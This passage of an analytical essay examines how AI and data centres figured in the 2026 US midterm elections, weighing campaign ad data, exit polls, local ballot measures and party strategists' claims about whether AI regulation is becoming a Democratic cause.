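These counts can't show how rare the last three subjects were. AdImpact and Pew started from advertisements that mentioned data centres, so they would have missed an advertisement about a chatbot and a teenager. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) searched more widely, for terms including "big tech", "online safety" and "kids online", but not for "extinction". The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, found matching messages from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns. Most were about the cost of living or corruption. A few candidates talked about protecting children or warned of AI's dangers.

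Tech Oversight says that campaigns poll and test a message before spending heavily on it. If so, campaign consultants probably expected messages about electricity bills to work better than warnings about superintelligence, even after Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news. That fits the British experiment in which environmental harms made people much more willing to act than extinction did. It doesn't suggest that talk of extinction drives Republicans away, since Democratic campaigns made the same choice for Democratic voters.

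One late campaign did attack Republicans over AI regulation itself. The Democratic group Tomorrow Together spent $4 million against four House Republicans who had voted for the 2025 budget bill containing the moratorium on state AI laws, as Curi reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026). The group's own polls had found voters in those districts more worried about efforts to block state AI laws than about data centres.

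### What voters said afterwards

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" one. Of that combined 56 percent, 65 percent voted Democratic and 33 percent Republican.

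Out of every 100 voters, then, about 36 called AI an important factor and voted Democratic. All 36 might have voted Democratic even if nobody had mentioned AI. People who already dislike the president's party can name AI as one more reason to vote against it, especially after months of Democratic advertisements about AI. To show that AI changed votes, pollsters would need to find people who switched because of it, ideally by interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign.

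The question also let voters call as many issues important as they liked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledged that only 3 percent chose AI data centres when an NBC poll in October asked for the single most important issue facing the country. Because the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, a voter angry about an electricity bill and one who feared superintelligence would have given the same answer.

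Most Republican voters in CBS News' exit poll opposed a data centre in their own community but still voted Republican (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). A Hart Research survey gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Climate Power, which wanted the issue to matter, commissioned the survey, and voters may favour a party on an issue simply because they already prefer that party.

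Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted, because people voted directly on data centres and didn't have to choose a party. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 measures, more than half of them in Ohio. But the measures were about where companies may build, and voters can ban a data centre without having any view on whether the government should test AI models.

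### War, prices and the national swing

The simplest explanation for the Democrats' victory is that the country was at war with Iran, petrol was expensive and Trump was unpopular. AI hardly features in that explanation. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters' main concerns were the economy, the price of fuel, corruption and the state of democracy. In Wisconsin, data centre advertisements made up about 14 percent of political spending on Facebook and Instagram, but a Marquette poll before the election found that voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

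Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements also tended to do worse than those who didn't. According to Reason, this may be because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats less to attack. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to raise the subject. Either way, the pattern doesn't support the idea that AI won the election for Democrats.

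Reason still argues that data centres mattered, because voters mainly feared that they would raise electricity prices. On that view, AI and the cost of living were partly the same issue. Aidan Yao, an investment analyst, went further and told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but that is hard to believe given how voters ranked their concerns.

### The advice to Republicans

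The Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group that campaigns mainly on protecting families, wrote a memo advising Republicans to recover voters' trust on AI through three issues that do not include extinction: child safety, national security and economic concerns.

The advice resembles what the group had said since its launch in March, when it called siding with big technology companies over families politically toxic. Its launch announcement also cited its own poll, in which 83 percent of likely voters were concerned about the development of AI. The group would therefore probably have recommended child safety whatever happened in November, so the memo is weak evidence that the election discredited other messages. The memo does show that experienced conservative campaigners see room for Republicans to support limits on AI.

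National security may be the hardest of the three to use. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." She was talking about China as a reason to build AI faster. A Republican could instead use national security to argue for testing models or guarding against cyberattacks, but the midterms offer little evidence on how voters would respond to that.

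### A Democratic cause?

A year before the midterms, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that worries about AI had no "anchor in one party". Democrats had just won off-year elections in which some candidates asked AI companies to pay for their own power. Weigel noted that AI fitted easily into what Democrats already campaigned on. They could talk about affordability and billionaires, and they could talk about chatbots as they had once talked about tobacco.

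After the midterms, Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, said voters had not known whom to trust on AI at the start of the campaign. He called the issue a "jump ball" and credited Trump with giving Democrats the lead, according to Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). His group's polls in the four districts it targeted showed Democrats ahead by 7 to 10 points on holding AI executives accountable. Flaherty has a clear interest in describing AI as a winning issue for his party. But Democrats did pay for most of the autumn's advertisements, and some returned to Congress promising to investigate the industry.

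So limits on AI may be becoming a partisan issue, mainly because of electricity prices, technology donors and Trump's alliance with the industry. Talk of extinction played a smaller part. Democrats demanded new rules after Coxon's warning in September, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning of human extinction. Even then, he was criticizing rich men who expect to survive the technology they are selling.

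The partisan coding of AI regulation is far from complete. Ron DeSantis and Donalds support state regulation, and the Democratic data analyst David Shor told a party conference that voters of both parties want AI regulated. Not all Democrats agree either, since Leading the Future's Democratic arm had intervened in 15 of the party's primaries by September. Opposition to data centres is also very different from AI safety policy, although the new House includes Rutinel and Wiener, who wrote some of the most far-reaching state AI laws.

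Republican legislators could respond by supporting limits on AI to protect themselves, as several candidates did over the summer, or by rejecting such limits as a Democratic cause. Their choice will matter even with a Democratic House. As Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the vote, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats can't reach 60 alone.
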